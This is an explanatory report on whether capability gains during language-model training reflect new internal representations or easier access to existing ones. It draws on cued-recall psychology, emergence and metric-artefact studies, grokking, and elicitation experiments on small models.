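# Do capability gains in training come from better concepts or from easier access to existing ones?

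## Two explanations for a rising score

Developers train a language model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, and they save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Researchers can give the same test to many checkpoints to follow how the model's abilities develop. A higher score at a later checkpoint has two broad explanations. The model may have formed a better representation of the task, meaning that its internal activity or weights now encode something about the task that they did not encode before. Or the representation may have existed already, and training may have improved access to it, so that the model uses it more reliably when asked an ordinary question.

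*How2Everything* (2026), which collects how-to procedures from the web and uses them to test language models, reports a typical case in its scores for ten checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. Over roughly the last 770,000 steps of the main training run, the score barely moved, from 1.51 to 1.59. A further, shorter stage of training then raised it to 6.39. These scores are low (a much larger model of the next generation reaches 43.16), but the last increase was fourfold, and longer answers don't explain it, because the average answer stayed at about 82 tokens. The scores are consistent with two explanations. The extra training may have taught the model how the steps of a procedure fit together, or the model may have already encoded much of this and learned to write the steps in a form that earns marks.

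Developers would like to know which explanation is right before they decide where to spend their computing budget. Evaluators who look for dangerous abilities worry that if a low score reflects poor access, a user with a better prompt may get more out of the model than the test did.

### Training stages and the inside of a model

Pretraining, the first and longest stage, adjusts the model's weights to predict each next token, a word or part of one, in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Many developers add mid-training, a shorter run on selected data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on OLMo-2's successor, describes pretraining, mid-training and an extension to longer texts. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model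 rates them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more probable.

*Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, argues that access explains most of what the stages after pretraining achieve. Elicitation means bringing out an ability that a model already has, whether by prompting, repeated sampling, direct steering of its activations or light fine-tuning. The article's main example is OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose developers raised its average evaluation score from 35 to 48 between two versions while leaving most of the pretraining untouched. The article also acknowledges that post-training can teach specific skills. It favors elicitation partly because nobody can easily tell whether a skill is entirely new, so it considers it safer to assume that the model met the skill in pretraining. That assumption needs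 independent support. The 13-point gain doesn't provide it, because training that uses little compute can still teach a model something.

Researchers have to look for such support inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer and token position it computes a vector of activations, the hidden state. A final matrix, the readout, turns the last layer's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Everything a user sees has passed through the readout, which the model also has to learn.

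He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, give a small example of what this can hide. The correct verb after "The keys to the cabinet" is "are". They took the hidden state that an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B, an open research model, computes for this prompt. The checkpoint's own readout scored "is" higher, but the finished model's readout scored "are" higher when given the same hidden state. Information can also be decoded without the readout by using a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a label directly from hidden states. Here the label is whether the subject is singular or plural. He and colleagues call information "available" once such a probe can decode it and "natively expressed" once the model's own readout prefers the correct answer.

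### Competence and available memories

Linguists and psychologists were drawing similar distinctions in the 1960s. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky separated competence, a person's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of the language in concrete situations. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an idealised speaker unaffected by memory limits, distraction and errors. Recorded speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so linguists, like children learning the language, have to work out the underlying rules from imperfect evidence. Chomsky described competence as a system of rules that can generate endlessly many sentences, and he rejected the view that it is an inventory of items.

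*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024), a study of small image models, applies this distinction to generative models. It compares a model to a bilingual person who usually speaks one language. An observer who never gives this person a reason to switch would underrate their command of the other language. The paper also cites BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. Language models did poorly on several of its tasks until researchers later used chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps. The paper attributes the earlier poor results to unsuitable prompts rather than a lack of competence in the models.

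Chomsky's argument was conceptual, whereas *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (Tulving and Pearlstone, 1966) reports a psychology experiment. Tulving and Pearlstone distinguished memory traces that are available in storage from those that are accessible under given conditions of recall. They saw that they had to treat all participants alike until the test to separate the two. Any difference afterwards would then be a difference in access.

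Their data came from 929 high-school students in the Toronto area. The students heard recorded lists of 12, 24 or 48 words, grouped under category names with one, two or four words per category. For example, "four-footed animals" was followed by "cow" and "rat". The students had to remember only the words. In every class, half the students then received booklets that listed the category names, and the other half received numbered blank lines. Students with the names recalled more words on all nine lists, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. It was largest for the list of 48 words from 48 categories, where students with the names recalled about 35 words, 19.8 (126%) more than those without.

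Tulving and Pearlstone checked whether students given category names as cues were just guessing. They used the list with the smallest significant difference, which had 24 words in six categories. Students with cues wrote down 3.1 more words than students without, and got 1.7 more correct. Published norms of what people say when they hear a category name implied that guessing would make only 0.16 of the extra words correct, so the cues had brought out words that the students had stored. Even with cues, students did not recall about 13 of the 48 words on the longest list, and the experiment did not establish whether those words were gone from memory or needed a better cue. Tulving and Pearlstone thought it quite possible that stronger cues would recover more, and concluded that nobody can infer what is available in memory from what is accessible.

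Recall fluctuates even under fixed conditions. Koriat (2000) describes a later experiment by Tulving in which people studied a list of words and then tried to recall it three times in a row. Only about half of the words were recalled on all three attempts.

The logic of the cued-recall design also applies to language models, and researchers have since built a related test for facts that a model stores but does not recall. Testing one checkpoint with two prompts meets Tulving and Pearlstone's condition, since the weights are identical until the test begins. Comparing two checkpoints on the same prompt does not, because the training between them may have changed what the model stores as well as how easily a question brings it out.

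### One score and two unknowns

A small calculation makes the ambiguity exact. Let *s* be the share of test items for which the model has an adequate representation, and let *r* be the chance that the prompt reaches a represented item and produces the right answer. If the model fails on everything it does not represent, then

accuracy = *s* × *r*.

If *r* stays at 0.6 while *s* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, accuracy rises from 0.30 to 0.54. The two scores are the same if *s* stays at 0.6 while *r* rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Other changes in *r* and *s* also produce these scores, including one in which the model loses part of what it represented.

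| What changed between the checkpoints | *s* | *r* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation only | 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.6 → 0.6 | 0.30 → 0.54 |
| Access only | 0.6 → 0.6 | 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.30 → 0.54 |
| Both improved | 0.5 → 0.75 | 0.6 → 0.72 | 0.30 → 0.54 |
| Representation shrank, access improved | 0.9 → 0.6 | 0.33 → 0.9 | 0.30 → 0.54 |

A larger test does not separate *s* from *r*, because it only measures their product more precisely. Tulving and Pearlstone also worked with a product: the number of words a student recalled equals the number of categories with at least one recalled word, multiplied by the average number of words recalled per such category. Both factors describe retrieval, and both can be counted from the students' booklets, so they could show that cues raised the number of categories but left the words per category at 2.32. Nobody can calculate *s* or *r* from a model's answers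 in this way.

The quantity *r* also includes much that has little to do with the model's internal workings. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable text generation, ambiguous wording and faulty answer parsing as reasons why a single failed item proves little, and defines capability by consistent behaviour over groups of similar items. Test settings can also differ between checkpoints. In *ArchSpace* (2026), a model built on the OLMo 3 design rose from 26.2 to 40.5 on a broad set of tests after mid-training, but the input limit was 8,000 tokens before that stage and 64,000 after it. It is unclear whether the longer limit mattered for these tests, so a careful comparison would hold it fixed.

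Elicitation can put a lower bound on what a model represents, but not an upper bound. Suppose a checkpoint scores 0.30 with a plain prompt and 0.50 with a better one. The weights have not changed, so *s* has not changed, and since *r* cannot exceed 1, *s* must be at least 0.50. Now suppose ten more prompts all fail to beat 0.50. The model may represent half of the items and reach all of that half, or it may represent every item and reach only half. An eleventh prompt might do better. A long and varied search that finds no improvement can reasonably lower one's confidence that anything remains to find, but it does not rule out a better prompt.

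The lower bound holds only if the score is corrected for guessing and the elicitation does not supply the answer. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses whenever it fails to reach an answer will get a quarter of those items right, so a score of 0.54 implies a product *s* × *r* of only about 0.39. A prompt that gives away the solution provides no evidence that the model had stored it, and fine-tuning may teach the model what it was supposed to uncover.

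When comparing checkpoints, better access is easier to demonstrate than better representation. Researchers can try to show it directly by finding a prompt that raises the earlier checkpoint's score to the later one's, preferably on the same items. To show that representations improved, they have to establish that the earlier checkpoint lacked something, which no number of failed prompts can do. Much of the research therefore examines hidden states or measures how much training a gain requires.

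### What it means for a model to have a capability

So far this report has used *s* for what the model has "got" without explaining what that means. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin address this question in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They begin with a view they think most practitioners hold, that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some set of background conditions. These conditions include the prompt, how the output is sampled and how the software splits text into tokens. On this view, the evidence is lopsided because reliable success under one set of conditions proves that the model can do the task, while failure under one set leaves the others untested.

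Harding and Sharadin find this view too generous. Their running example is Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without error because he recognises each vase and has seen its label before. He may still be unable to detect a forgery. Language models raise the same problem. Earlier researchers found that GPT-4 had memorised much of a standard dataset for testing causal reasoning. They also found that BERT, an older model, owed much of its success at judging whether one sentence follows from another to shortcuts such as counting shared words. In a toy example, a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model's correct answer is not evidence that it can add.

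They therefore say that a model has a capability if, in some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it is "trying", meaning that its output is best explained as directed at the task. They don't intend the word to imply anything about a mind. Under their behavioural test, if the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. Evaluators discard the outputs that fail the test and judge the model on the rest.

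In terms of the small model above, this splits *r* into the chance that a prompt gets the model to attempt the task and the chance that an attempt succeeds. Few-shot prompting, which places solved examples before the question, works at least partly by getting the model to attempt the right task. Chain-of-thought prompting, on their account, raises the success rate of the attempts. Training against harmful outputs mostly makes attempts rarer. They infer that the underlying ability usually survives such training, because the training changes the weights relatively little, further fine-tuning easily undoes it, and suitable prompts get around it. So a fall in a score, like a rise, may not reflect a change in the underlying ability.

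Their account explains well why a success may not count as evidence of a capability, but it is less helpful for showing that a capability is absent. The definition covers every possible set of background conditions, while their evaluation protocol tries several, so a conclusion that a model lacks a capability is only as reliable as the search for conditions that would reveal it. They accept that behavioural evidence may not settle the best explanation of an output and that researchers may have to examine the model's internal computation. Because they identify a model by its architecture and weights, the checkpoints before and after fine-tuning are different models, and success after tuning is at most indirect evidence about the earlier one. They consider that evidence stronger when the tuning takes less computation, and they suggest the amount required as a possible measure of how hard a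 capability is to elicit.

### Where the distinction strains

Representation and access can change together, and the gain then has no unique division. In the table's third row, *s* rises by 0.25 and *r* by 0.12. The rise in *s* alone would have added 0.15 to accuracy and the rise in *r* alone 0.06, which leaves 0.03 of the total gain of 0.24 that exists only because both rose. He and colleagues meet the same leftover inside the model. A token's score is the product of the hidden state *h* and that token's row *w* in the readout, so between two checkpoints it changes by

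Δ*h*·*w* + *h*·Δ*w* + Δ*h*·Δ*w*.

The last term belongs to neither side. The two sides also interact during training, so an improvement in one can cause an improvement in the other. Each training example pulls the readout row of the correct token towards the current hidden state, so the readout adapts to whatever the hidden states encode at the time. Corrections to the hidden states, in turn, pass through the readout. Researchers can still measure each side separately, or hold one fixed, but a statement such as "70% of the gain was access" depends on a convention for assigning the joint term.

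The other, more serious difficulty concerns tasks with many steps. Storing an item and finding it are plainly different for a list of words, but they may not be for a mathematical proof. A model might represent every theorem a proof needs and correctly check each step it is shown, yet still be unable to choose the steps. Choosing them is what most people mean by being able to prove the result, so counting it as access would leave very little to call capability. The small model treats competence as a stock of items, a picture that Chomsky rejected and that suits facts much better than reasoning. The BIG-bench result is open to the same doubt, because a model that writes out intermediate steps may be working out an answer that its hidden states did not contain beforehand.

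A model must be able to produce an output with some reliability, not just with non-zero probability, to count as having the capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It could produce any existing proof by chance, but it has no ability to prove anything. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes a standard of reliability with two thresholds on the probability of solving a problem. Below a vanishingly small value, the problem counts as out of reach, and above a higher value, the model counts as reliably able to solve it.

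The choice of the higher threshold can determine which explanation applies. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right independently with probability 0.8, it solves the whole problem about 11% of the time. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.95, the model solves the problem about 60% of the time, without having learned any step it could not already perform. With the threshold at 50%, this counts as a new capability, but with the threshold at 10%, the model had the capability at both checkpoints and now uses it more reliably.

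## What the shape of a learning curve can show

A learning curve plots a model's score against the amount of training or, when researchers compare several models, against their size. Some curves climb steadily, while others stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply. A sudden rise doesn't reliably mean that the model formed a new concept, nor does a steady rise reliably mean that it became more fluent with concepts it already had. The scoring rule can make steady improvement look sudden, and averaging many jumps can produce a steady climb.

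### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these sudden gains come from the researcher's choice of metric. Their argument was about models of different sizes, but it applies equally to successive checkpoints of one model.

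The arithmetic is that of the ten-step problem above. If a test requires all *L* tokens of an answer to be right, and the model gets each one right independently with probability *p*, then

score = *p*^*L*.

For an answer of 20 tokens, the score behaves as follows.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Share of answers fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.01 |
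| 0.90 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 0.98 | 0.4 | 0.67 |

The rise from 0.70 to 0.80 can't be seen on most graphs of the score, while the slightly smaller rise from 0.90 to 0.98 looks like a breakthrough. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not really independent, but the formula reproduces the shape of the published curves.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can make gradual improvement look sudden. The tests used four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Scored by exact match, the models seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when answers were four or five digits long. When the same outputs were scored by the number of tokens that would need correcting, the improvement was smooth. Adding test questions showed that even the smallest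 model did better than chance. In BIG-bench, two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the claimed cases of emergence.

Multiple-choice tests have a similar effect, since the score on a question changes only when the model starts to rank the correct option above the best wrong one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, makes the general point that if a hidden quantity rises smoothly and the test reports only whether it exceeds a threshold, the result can jump from 0 to 1.

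Some jumps remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored intermediate checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, two collections of multiple-choice exam questions. It used the probability the model gave the correct option and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities. The curves for both measures still bent sharply once the model's general prediction error had fallen below a certain level. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists modular arithmetic and some translation tasks among the tasks where jumps remain. It also objects to a formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps in BIG-bench. The formula gives four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% a value of 8.5, too low to count as emergence despite the jump from 20% to 90%.

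The metric effect weakens the case for a sudden change in representation, but it is not evidence that the gain came from easier access to existing concepts. Accuracy per token may have risen because the model encoded the task better or because it used the same encoding more reliably.

### How an average can hide jumps

Researchers usually measure progress in pretraining by the loss, which is lower the more probability the model gives to the correct next token. Averaged over a large body of text, the loss falls smoothly. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in their contexts and found many whose loss fell from high to low within a short stretch of training, at widely different times. The paper illustrates this with examples chosen for their clarity, five from each tenth of the training range, so they show that such drops occur throughout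 training but not what share of tokens have them.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) separates the loss by example, then splits the loss on individual examples further, because one example may depend on several things the model learns at different times. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), an earlier study of the language model BERT, describes a training run in which performance on phrases went through clear transitions while the overall validation loss fell gradually.

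If a model learned each of 1,000 test items in a single moment, with those moments spread evenly over training, its average score would climb in a nearly straight line. The same would happen if the model had already stored all the items and each became accessible at a different moment. Whether a curve is smooth or sharp is therefore poor evidence of whether learning was gradual or sudden.

### Grokking: structure that forms before the score moves

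In a few small networks, researchers have worked out what happened before a jump. The best-understood case is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then rather suddenly gets them right. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains one instance in detail.

Researchers trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the kind of network used for language models, to add numbers modulo 113. Modular addition wraps around like a clock, so 9 + 5 gives 2 on a 12-hour clock, and 100 + 20 gives 7 on a clock with 113 positions. They trained the network repeatedly on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low for around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, before rising to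 nearly 100%.

From the weights and activations they worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number *a* into a position on a circle, at the angle 2π*ka*/113, and does this for five different values of *k*, called frequencies. It combines the positions of *a* and *b* with standard trigonometric identities. Each candidate answer *c* then receives a score based on

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

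which is largest when *c* is the correct sum on the 113-position clock. The correct answer gets the maximum at all five frequencies, whereas a wrong answer that does well at one tends to do badly at others, so adding the cosines makes the correct answer stand out. When the researchers removed the five frequencies, performance fell to chance. When they removed all the others, it improved slightly.

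The researchers used their knowledge of the algorithm to define two progress measures, which change steadily before the visible jump. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies are kept in its output. Excluded loss is its loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to rely on the general method instead of memorised answers.

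| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The components that perform the addition, which Nanda and colleagues call a circuit, formed well before the test score jumped. The jump came during cleanup, when weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks the weights, removed the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, describes the memorised solution as noise that had been interfering with the general one. Much of the jump therefore looks like better access to a method the network had already built. But restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, which means the method itself was also still improving.

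The long delay before test loss falls depends on the training set-up. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks did not grok, and with enough training data, the training and test losses fell together. The measures apply only to this task and require knowledge of the finished network's frequencies, so nobody could have used them to forecast the jump. Even a perfect test score does not show which method a network learned. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews later work in which different training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different ways of doing the same addition.

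### Chance differences between training runs

Most published curves come from one training run per model. Each run depends on a random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) repeated runs with many seeds in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* to see how much a breakthrough depended on the seed.

In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters: those that had learned to handle longer numbers and those that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common result changed from failure to success at a particular size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size and plotted performance against size could have seen either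 a sudden jump or a nearly straight line, depending on the random seeds.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, so all-or-nothing scoring did not produce them. The first successful runs did appear abruptly, once the models had three layers or two attention heads per layer (attention heads are explained below). Most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes, so a single series of models may first succeed at a size far above what the skill requires.

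Their experiment with MMLU bears more directly on access. They made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, for each training mixture. They replaced each copy's last attention layer and readout with random weights, then continued training all the weights on news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near 0%. At 10%, one cluster stayed near 0% and another reached at least 25%. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or better. The two clusters also appeared in the continuous loss on MMLU, so the jump was not just an effect of scoring by accuracy, though the loss on the training text formed a single smooth peak. Random guessing scores 25% on this test, so a copy scoring near 0% usually failed to give a valid answer. Much of the jump therefore came from learning the answer format, which is a gain in access, and only the part above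 25% could reflect knowledge of the subjects.

A third experiment tested which of two grammatical rules a model had learned. Small models had to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". Every question in training fitted both a rule based on sentence structure, which is correct for English, and one based on word order. The researchers then tested the models on sentences where the rules disagree. With a training mixture in which 10% of the sentences favoured the structural rule, some of the 80 seeds scored around 0% and others between 80% and 100%. A score of 0% means that the model consistently applied the word-order rule, so it is better evidence of what the model learned than inconsistent errors would be. However, a model that always uses one rule could still encode something of the other.

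### Sudden gains and attention patterns

Comparing the finished models doesn't show what changes within a single run when performance jumps. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines this in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size and 154 checkpoints per run. Each task was a single prompt with one correct next token. The model had to finish repeating a string of numbers, complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, or identify which of two people in a sentence received something.

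The researchers tracked the probability of the correct token, a continuous measure. It stayed very small and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The timing of the jump varied across seeds. Larger models usually learned to repeat the string earlier. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned to do it, while some smaller models never did.

The jumps coincided with changes in attention patterns. An attention head passes information between tokens, and its attention pattern is the weight each token places on itself and on every earlier token. Before the jump on the repetition task, the important heads spread their weight roughly evenly. Afterwards, one head concentrated its weight on the previous token and another on the token to copy.

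To test whether these patterns caused the gain, Baherwani and colleagues recorded them at the checkpoint just after the jump and inserted them into the checkpoint just before it, without changing its weights. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the difference in probability. The earlier checkpoint could therefore already produce the right answer once the right information reached the right place.

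But the two checkpoints were usually only 1,000 training steps apart, so the result does not show how long the rest of the mechanism had been in place. The researchers also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt and took the inserted patterns from a model that could already solve it, so the intervention supplied part of the solution. Whether that part counts as access depends on the task. When the task is to copy a token, finding the token is most of the skill. The same difficulty arose earlier with choosing the steps of a proof.

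Performance on different prompts for the same task also jumped at different times. In seven runs of the largest model, Baherwani and colleagues compared the 16 most important attention heads for different repetition prompts. The overlap was on average nearly five times what random selection would give, though in one run it was only 1.4 times. They speculate that a model may learn the algorithm at one point in training and learn when to apply it at others. If so, the later jumps would be gains in access to an existing algorithm. The overlap fits this account but does not establish it.

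They also trained small transformers on an artificial task where the correct attention pattern is known. Each of 16 output bits depended on whether an odd number of certain input bits were 1, and the model had to learn which inputs mattered for each output. With eight relevant inputs per output, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers biased its attention towards the correct inputs, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps. Finding the relevant inputs was therefore much slower than learning to compute with them. This differs from grokking, where the network has already fitted its training data by the time its test score jumps. It is unclear whether attention also explains jumps on harder tasks or in models with more than a billion parameters.

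### The order in which skills appear

Even if the timing of a jump depends partly on luck, several jumps might still occur in a regular order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, which holds that skills emerge during pretraining in a stable order across models, with simple skills before the skills composed from them. They tested it with 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. For example, one simple task was to turn "run" into "running", and a corresponding composite task was to turn "run" into "RUNNING". The models came from the OLMo, LLM360 and Pythia families and had 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and the tests used about 20 checkpoints per model.

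In one study, a skill counted as learned at the first checkpoint where a model got more than 80% of the answers exactly right. Models learned skills in a similar order, even when they were trained on different data. Over 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders (1 means identical) averaged 0.81 and never fell below 0.64. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic came late. Skills that combine two simpler ones appeared no earlier than either component in 54 of 76 comparisons, before one of them in 19, and before both in three.

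The scoring rule alone predicts some of this order. If a model gets each of two components right 85% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets both right about 72% of the time. The components have then passed the 80% mark before the composite, even if the model has nothing more to learn about combining them. A composite that appears before its component is more informative, because it suggests that the model could already do the component but the simpler test did not bring it out, or that the model solved the composite by another route. All three such cases involved naming a first letter. The published example of the simple version uses a whole sentence, while the composites use single words, so the two may not have tested quite the same skill.

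The regularity also depends on how one defines emergence. When Liu and colleagues dated each skill by when a model reached a set fraction of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They suggest that a weak model can pass such a relative threshold without being competent, whereas a fixed threshold marks when the computation starts to work, plausibly because a circuit has formed. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not look for the circuits.

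The researchers did connect the curves to the models' internal activity through function vectors. A function vector is an average of a model's activations over prompts for one task, and it captures which task the model is performing. Composite tasks with similar vectors had similar learning curves, and the researchers could use this similarity to predict the curve of a task they had left out. The predictions explained on average between 68% and 84% of the curve's variation, depending on the model. But the researchers computed the vectors only from prompts that the model answered correctly, so the vectors cannot show what a model encoded before it began to succeed.

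### What a curve alone permits

A learning curve shows that a model began to succeed between two checkpoints, with a particular prompt and scoring rule. If the success is reliable and does not come from guessing or memorised answers, the representation it requires must exist by the later checkpoint, but the curve does not show how much earlier it formed. In the grokking experiment, the test score showed that the algorithm existed by around epoch 10,000, but it had begun to form thousands of epochs earlier.

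*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking any claimed jump against other metrics, data subsets and prompts, and against the underlying mechanism. The first three checks can show that a jump is an artefact of the test, but a jump that passes them may still be a gain in access, as the MMLU experiment illustrates. Zhao and colleagues also cite work in which fine-tuning brought out an ability in models that had seemed too small for it. A readout that lags behind the hidden states can delay a score too. Finding out when the representation formed requires evidence from inside the model or from an intervention, such as patching attention patterns.

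As with better prompts, an intervention that works at an earlier checkpoint can show that the representation was present earlier than previously estimated, but a failed intervention does not show that it was missing.

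## Small models trained on known concepts

Nobody knows everything in a large language model's training text, so when an early checkpoint answers a question correctly, researchers often can't tell whether it combined things it had learned or had seen the answer. Training a small model from scratch on artificial data removes much of this uncertainty, because the researchers choose the concepts and which combinations of them the model sees. They can also repeat the run with new random seeds and test each checkpoint in several ways to find out whether it could already do something its ordinary outputs did not show.

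### Concepts as coordinates

Park and colleagues took this approach with small diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise that has been added to training images, then generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. The models in this study also received a conditioning vector, a short list of numbers that describes the image to draw, as a prompt would.

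Each image was 32 pixels square and showed one circle, either large or small and either red or blue. Park and colleagues describe such data with a concept space, a coordinate system in which each axis stands for one independent property of the images. Here the axes are colour and size, so the four kinds of circle sit at the corners of a square. The researchers trained the models on large red, large blue and small red circles, with 2,048 images of each, and tested them on small blue ones, a combination the models had never seen. They say a model has the capability to alter a concept if it can take any kind of image from training and produce the counterpart with that concept changed, and they don't require any particular method of prompting.

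To follow a model through this space, the researchers requested small blue circles at successive checkpoints and used classifiers to identify the size and colour in the generated images. They call these classifiers probes, but the classifiers take finished images as input and, unlike the linear probes described earlier, don't directly measure hidden states.

How quickly a model learned a concept depended on what Park and colleagues call its concept signal,

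σᵢ = |∂*G*(*z*)/∂*z*ᵢ|,

where *z* is the list of concept values and *G* is the process that turns the list into an image. The signal is strong if a small change in the concept changes the image a lot. The researchers adjusted the colour signal through the contrast between the two colours. A strong signal might come from a red of (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and a blue of (0.1, 0.1, 0.9), given as amounts of red, green and blue light, and a weak one from (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). The squared difference between a red and a blue pixel is 16 times larger in the first pair, so training penalises a model more for confusing the colours. With greater contrast, models needed fewer training steps to draw small blue circles with 80% accuracy. Increasing the difference in size had the same effect.

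When one concept's signal was much stronger than the other's, the models went through a stage that Park and colleagues call concept memorisation. A model asked for a small blue circle instead drew a kind it had seen in training, which was small and red if size had the stronger signal, or large and blue if colour did. With more training, the model's path through concept space turned sharply towards the correct corner, but neither the loss nor the accuracy curve clearly showed this turn.

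Park and colleagues reproduced the shape of these paths with a simple equation in which a point moves towards a target that shifts from the wrong corner to the right one. The fit is good, but they built the shift into the equation, so the equation describes the turn without explaining what happens inside the network.

### Three ways to ask for a small blue circle

They suspected that a model had already learned to vary colour and size separately by the turn, and that later training only connected the ordinary request to this ability. To test this, they took checkpoints from five runs with a fairly weak colour signal and asked for small blue circles in three ways.

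| Method | What the model receives | Settings tried | When it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | The usual request, with blue as (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) | One | From about 8,000 training steps in some runs; not at all in others |
| Overprompting | A request for a stronger blue, up to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95) | Five, including the plain one, with the best score reported | From about 6,000 steps in every run |
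| Latent intervention | The usual request, with the model's internal vector changed | 16 | From about 6,000 steps in every run |

For the latent intervention, the researchers worked on the vector *h* into which a small part of the model, the embedding module, converts the request. They replaced it with

*h*′ = *h* + α*h*_blue − β*h*_large.

To find the blue direction, they passed a very blue request through the same embedding module. The term *h*_blue is the part of *h* along this direction, and they obtained *h*_large in a similar way. They tried four values of α and four of β.

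In the runs where plain prompting eventually worked, the model could thus draw the right image about 2,000 steps before it did so on an ordinary request. A learning curve based on plain prompting would have dated the ability too late in these runs and missed it in the others.

The same gap appeared when captions were incomplete. In a version with circles and triangles, the researchers hid the colour label for half of the red triangles and tested the models on blue triangles, which were absent from the training data. The models reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps with overprompting, while three of the five runs with plain prompting still failed after 2,000.

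### Whether the intervention supplies the answer

Two facts count against the objection that adding "blue" to a model that fails to draw blue amounts to giving it the answer. First, the blue direction comes from the model's own encoding of colour and contains no information from images of small blue circles. Every model had seen blue circles in training, but none had seen blue combined with small, and adding the direction does not provide a way to combine the two. Second, the same interventions failed before about 6,000 steps. If adding the direction were enough to make any network produce the right image, it should also have worked on earlier checkpoints, so training must have changed something in the network that the intervention relies on.

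The researchers did help somewhat, since they knew which concept the model was neglecting and searched for a strength that worked. Their help was similar to the category names in Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment, which gave students a place to look but not the words to write down.

A gradual change could also produce much of the same pattern. Suppose a circle comes out blue once the strength of the request, multiplied by the network's responsiveness to colour, passes a threshold. The blue value exceeds the red one by 0.2 in the plain request and by 0.9 in the strongest overprompt. If responsiveness grows steadily during training, the stronger request will pass the threshold earlier, and there need not be a particular moment when the capability appears. But then interventions of different strengths should start to work at different times, whereas overprompting and the latent intervention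 began to work at about the same time in all five runs. The overprompting score at each checkpoint is the best of five strengths, so it is hard to see whether stronger requests succeeded earlier. Separate curves for each strength would help settle this. Park and colleagues believe that the capability appears suddenly even inside the network, and they contrast this with grokking, where the internal method builds up gradually.

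They also tried classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that exaggerates the difference between a diffusion model's predictions with and without a request. It helped only after the transition. They conclude from these results that no form of prompting can produce the right image before the transition, but they showed this only for the methods they tried. The ability had therefore formed by 6,000 steps, and may have formed earlier.

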